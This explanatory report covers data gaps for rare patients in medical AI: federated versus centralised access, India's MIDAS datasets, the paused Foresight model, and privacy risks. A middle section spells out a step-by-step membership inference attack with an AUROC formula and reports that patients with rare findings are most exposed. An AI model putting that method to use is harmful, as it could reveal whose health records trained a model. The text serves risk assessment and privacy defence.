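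Recruiting volunteers is also expensive. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, has budgeted £62 million for a study of 100,000 people aged 8 to 18, or about £620 each. It designed the study to include all ethnic and socioeconomic groups, but a group making up 1% of participants would still number only about 1,000. The American All of Us programme concentrates its recruitment on groups that earlier research left out.

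### Sending the analysis to the data

Legal restrictions or a wish to keep control of patients' records often stop hospitals from sending them elsewhere. *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences* (Rujano, Boiten and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of handling this. The first is a centralised system, such as the French Health Data Hub, in which one organisation links insurance, hospital and death records. A scientific committee and the data protection authority review each project, and researchers then work in a secure online space that holds only the data they need. They can take out anonymised results but not records.

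In a federated system, each hospital keeps its records and runs the analysis itself. The hospitals first convert their data to a common format, as in Hripcsak and colleagues' study of drug sequences. A coordinator sends the same program to all of them and combines the results. To train a model this way, each hospital adjusts a copy on its own patients' data and returns the changed parameters, which the coordinator averages.

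Rujano and colleagues conclude that federated systems are easier to expand and make it easier to comply with the law, while centralised systems make it easier to link and standardise records. Linking matters for patients with rare combinations of findings, because those findings may be recorded at different hospitals. If a patient's kidney disease is recorded at one hospital and her hearing loss at another, an analysis that runs separately at each will not identify her as having both.

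Privacy rules within a network can also hide patients with rare symptom combinations. Many data holders refuse to release counts below a minimum, often five. If 100 hospitals each have three patients with the same rare combination, the network has 300 such patients, but the coordinator receives no counts. Training a shared model avoids this problem, but each hospital's three patients have little influence on the parameters that hospital returns.

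### India's MIDAS collections

Records from rich countries cannot fill every gap in medical datasets. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a study in which models trained on American and European chest X-rays lost up to 25 percentage points of AUROC on African patients, even after further training. The paper presents Medical Imaging Datasets for India (MIDAS) as an alternative, in which local institutions collect the images and decide who may use them.

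MIDAS grades each dataset from 0 to 100 on its representativeness, documentation, technical quality and governance. Outside auditors check the dataset before release. The first to reach the "Gold" grade, in October 2024, has 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six Indian cancer centres. A dataset on lesions of the dura, the membrane around the brain, followed in March 2025. Both include patients' age, gender and ethnicity, which many public datasets lack.

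The mouth images come from people who reached a cancer centre, so they probably include few early lesions and few patients who live far from a specialist. Staff of the council that helps run MIDAS co-wrote the paper, which reports 738 downloads of the mouth dataset in a month but no results from models trained on it.

### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight is the most direct attempt to use a whole country's records to learn about kinds of patients who are rarely observed. *Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version that learned from doctors' notes as well as coded data. The national version used only coded events, such as diagnoses, operations, prescriptions and vaccinations. According to NHS England, its data included more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, dated between November 2018 and December 2023.

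That is about 175 events per person, compared with nearly 1,000 in Comet's data. The project's figures vary, from about 8 billion events in the slides *UK AI 2025* (2025) to 13 billion events from 51 million people on the poster *Foresight-SDE*. Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, called the data "broad but shallow" in an announcement from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at University College London Hospitals and said the team would like to add notes, blood tests and scans. In *SurvivEHR*, Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues trained a model on fewer people with more events each. Its data covered 23 million patients of British family doctors (GPs), with about 330 events per patient.

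The researchers argue that national data represent minority groups and rare diseases, and they are right about the number of people. A disease that affects 1 person in 100,000 would have about 570 patients in England, 17 of them in a group that makes up 3% of the population. National records also avoid the bias that arises when only healthy people volunteer. But complete coverage does not correct diagnoses that doctors missed or add tests that nobody ordered, so it does not justify the British Heart Foundation's claim that the model could make "unbiased predictions" for all demographic groups and rare conditions.

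The team had permission to use the data only for COVID-19 research. In June 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that it had not known that GP data collected for this research were being used to train an AI model. Each GP practice is legally responsible for its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), so the doctors had a direct interest in whether this use was allowed.

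The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England defended its controls but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, warned in a statement from RCGP (2025) that losing patients' trust would undermine any benefits of AI.

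The project was still on hold in autumn 2026, according to *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a privacy campaign group that is very hostile to it. The group says the Information Commissioner found that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, was legally responsible for the data, so the complaint against Health Data Research UK, the institute whose centre arranged access, lapsed.

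In an August 2026 preprint that medConfidential quotes, the researchers report that before they lost access, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and run initial tests on COVID-19 outcomes. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has since submitted the project for approval.

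There are therefore no published accuracy figures for the national model, either overall or for rare conditions or minority groups. The team's tests covered only outcomes related to COVID-19, so any figures would have been narrow. Foresight shows that a model can be trained on a whole country's records, but there is no evidence yet on whether this helps the kinds of patients who rarely appear in the data.

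According to MediFormatica, the health department planned in November 2025 to let researchers use the pandemic GP data for other purposes, through a direction called "GP Data for Consented Research". medConfidential reports that a new direction allowed such reuse in 2026. Judging by the title, the direction is meant for studies whose participants gave consent, so it may not cover a model trained on everyone's data.

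Distrust can make a dataset smaller and less representative. About 60,000 more people opted out of sharing their NHS data over four months in 2026, and a health minister blamed mistrust of Palantir, an American software company that works for the NHS (Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). Those 60,000 are about 0.1% of 57 million people, but if half of them belonged to one group of 570,000, the data would lose about 5% of that group.

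### How membership inference works

Removing names from records does not fully protect the patients, because a model's answers can reveal whose records trained it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) set out the basic attack, which exploits the fact that models tend to be slightly more confident about cases they learned from. A current version works like this:

1. The attacker gets hold of a person's record, such as a chest X-ray with its diagnosis.
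2. The attacker submits the X-ray to the model and notes the probability it gives to the correct diagnosis.
3. The attacker collects the probabilities that similar models, called reference models, give for the same X-ray. Ideally, some of these models trained on it and some did not.
4. If the first probability looks more like those from models that trained on the X-ray, the attacker concludes that the person's data were in the training set.

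The strength of the attack on one record can be expressed as an AUROC, the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not:

AUROC of the attack = Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₀²))

*m*₁ and *s*₁ are the average and standard deviation of the confidence, on the log-odds scale, of models trained on the record. *m*₀ and *s*₀ are the corresponding values for models not trained on it, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table compares two invented patients, with both standard deviations set to 0.8.

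| | Typical patient | Patient with a rare combination |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence if not trained on the record | 90% | 30% |
| Model's confidence if trained on the record | 91% | 80% |
| AUROC of the attack | 0.54 | 0.98 |

The attack is little better than guessing for the typical patient but nearly always right for the second patient. If one patient in 1,000 is like the second, the average over all patients is still about 0.54, which doesn't show the high risk to such patients.

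### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk for individual patients in seven datasets of medical images, heart tracings and health records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models were trained on any given patient's data and about 100 were not. Attack success over whole datasets was close to chance, but every dataset had a small number of highly vulnerable patients, and for some the attack was almost perfect.

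Larger models exposed many more people. On skin photographs, no patients had an attack AUROC of at least 0.95 with the smallest model. As model size increased, the share rose to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000, and finally 1 in 10 with the largest model. The larger models were also better at diagnosis.

The team then checked which groups the 1% of records most vulnerable to attack came from. The last column below converts the published changes into the chance that a record from each group is in that 1%. For an average record, the chance is 1%.

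| Dataset | Group | Share of the most vulnerable records, compared with share of all records | Chance of being among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, Boston | Patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| | Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| | Patients on Medicaid | +126% | 2.3% |
| Mammograms, Atlanta | Benign finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
| | Finding that suggests cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |

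The figures for mammograms with a suspicious finding are striking because the models were trained only to estimate breast density, without labels showing which women had a finding. Most of the groups that stood out among the vulnerable records made up less than 20% of their dataset. However, the overall correlation between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, and a few comparisons showed no significant difference. Most people in the small groups were not at extreme risk.

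Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly released chest X-ray models, using just one reference model and an ordinary computer. The attack had an AUROC of 0.61 on one and 0.65 on the other. The people in each model's training data came from a different hospital than the people who were not in it, so the attack may have partly detected differences between the hospitals.

A real attacker also starts with worse odds than in these experiments, where half of the patients were in each training set. Suppose a model learned from 5,000 of a city's million residents. An attack that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 4,000 people who were in the data and 9,950 who were not. A flagged person would have a 29% chance of being in the data, 57 times the chance for a random resident.

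What an attacker learns depends on the dataset. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how well patients will respond to a cancer drug, where everyone in the training data has cancer. Finding out that someone was in Foresight's training data would reveal almost nothing, because nearly everyone in England was. Specialist collections, which supply the most cases of a rare disease, therefore carry the greater risk from this attack. National datasets carry other risks, such as a model reproducing parts of a record.

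Models of health records have been tested less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no clear difference between patients in a model's training data and those outside it, even when the attacker had a long stretch of the patient's history. But it calls for tests on individuals and warns that an attack working from something as specific as a unique diagnosis would be serious. In Knolle and colleagues' emergency data, some patients remained vulnerable when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

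### Why the useful patients are the identifiable ones

A rare patient's record helps a model most when the model cannot work out the answer from anyone else's record. For the same reason, including that record noticeably changes the model's behaviour. Feldman's measure of memorisation and the membership attack both rely on this change. In the earlier example, a model labelled a patient correctly 95% of the time when trained with that patient's record and 10% of the time when trained without it. An attacker who guesses "in the data" when the model gets the label right, and "not in the data" otherwise, is correct for 95% of such patients who were in the data and 90% of those who were not.

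The findings in a record can also identify a patient. If four findings each affect 1% of people independently, the expected number of people in England with all four is 0.57. Anyone who knows these four facts about a neighbour could probably pick out the neighbour's record without a name, and then read the rest of it. Deleting one of the findings would make the neighbour harder to identify but would remove the combination that made the record useful.

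Contributing data can affect a patient's own care. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained models on patients' older records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. These models tended to predict that the patients' health was unchanged. When patients returned with a new condition, the models missed it significantly more often than models that had never been trained on their records.

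Most of the changes were small, but for some records the predicted probability moved by more than 70 percentage points, and the effect could last for over 25 years. On emergency records, it changed 2.25% of later predictions by a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and 0.04% by logistic regression. Hospitals cannot easily exclude the affected patients, because once names are removed it is hard to tell who contributed. If doctors in England used a model trained on the whole country's records, nearly all their patients would have contributed to the training data.

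### What differential privacy costs small groups

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. In its strict form, it requires that for every possible result,

P(result with the patient's data) ≤ e^*ε* · P(result without the patient's data)

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller *ε* means stronger protection. With *ε* = 1, including a patient can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. To achieve this in a neural network, developers cap how much each record can change the parameters at each step and add random noise. In practice they use a slightly looser version of the rule.

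The limit restricts what a model can learn from a single case. With *ε* = 1, including the memorised patient above could raise the model's chance of a correct label from 10% to at most 27%. If three patients share the pattern, the limit rises to about 96%, which would allow the model to learn it, although the added noise may still prevent this.

The noise also affects small groups more than large ones. Suppose researchers want to publish the share of a group admitted to hospital, and the true share is 20%. Adding the standard noise for differential privacy to the number of admissions adds an error to the published share with a standard deviation of √2/(*ε* · *n*) for a group of *n* patients. If researchers ask ten such questions about the same patients, each question gets a tenth of the total *ε*. The table assumes a total *ε* of 1 and gives standard deviations in percentage points.

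| Patients in the group | Ordinary sampling error | Privacy noise, one question | Privacy noise, ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.09 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |

Protecting privacy barely reduces accuracy for the largest group, but it makes the answers to ten questions useless for the smallest. The noise added for privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the sampling error, so recruiting more patients from a small group greatly reduces the accuracy lost by protecting them. Training a neural network involves different calculations, so the table illustrates the pattern but does not predict how much accuracy a particular model would lose.

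In Knolle and colleagues' privacy audit, differential privacy reduced the attacks' success for all patients. At *ε* = 1, a few patients were still more exposed than the guarantee seemed to allow, because the guarantee covered each record separately and these patients had contributed several. Protecting all of a patient's records together requires more noise. The team is optimistic about the method and cites research in which strong protection reduced accuracy only slightly. But it does not report how the accuracy loss differed between large and small groups, and a small average loss could hide a large one for rare patients.

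Federated training does not prevent these attacks, because they target the finished model. Restricting who can query the model helps. TUM (2026), the Munich university where Knolle works, recommends this together with a check of each patient's risk before release. Foresight's model never left NHS England's secure environment, which protected patients from outside attackers but also prevented outside researchers from testing it.

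### Rules on representative data

The rules on representativeness set general aims, not minimum numbers for each group. The European Union's AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place and setting of use. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. Guiding principles that the FDA published with Canadian and British regulators in 2021 call for datasets that represent the intended patients, and the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 asks manufacturers to describe their data and report performance by subgroup. The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group of researchers and patients published in 2024, ask the creators of datasets to document who is included and who is missing, and developers to check how their models perform for groups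 at risk of harm. None of these three documents is legally binding. The memorisation bias study notes that training on the population a model will serve, as the AI Act encourages, makes the model more likely to assess people whose records it learned from. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) adds that the Act requires developers to reduce the risk that models memorise sensitive data but does not explicitly mention membership inference.
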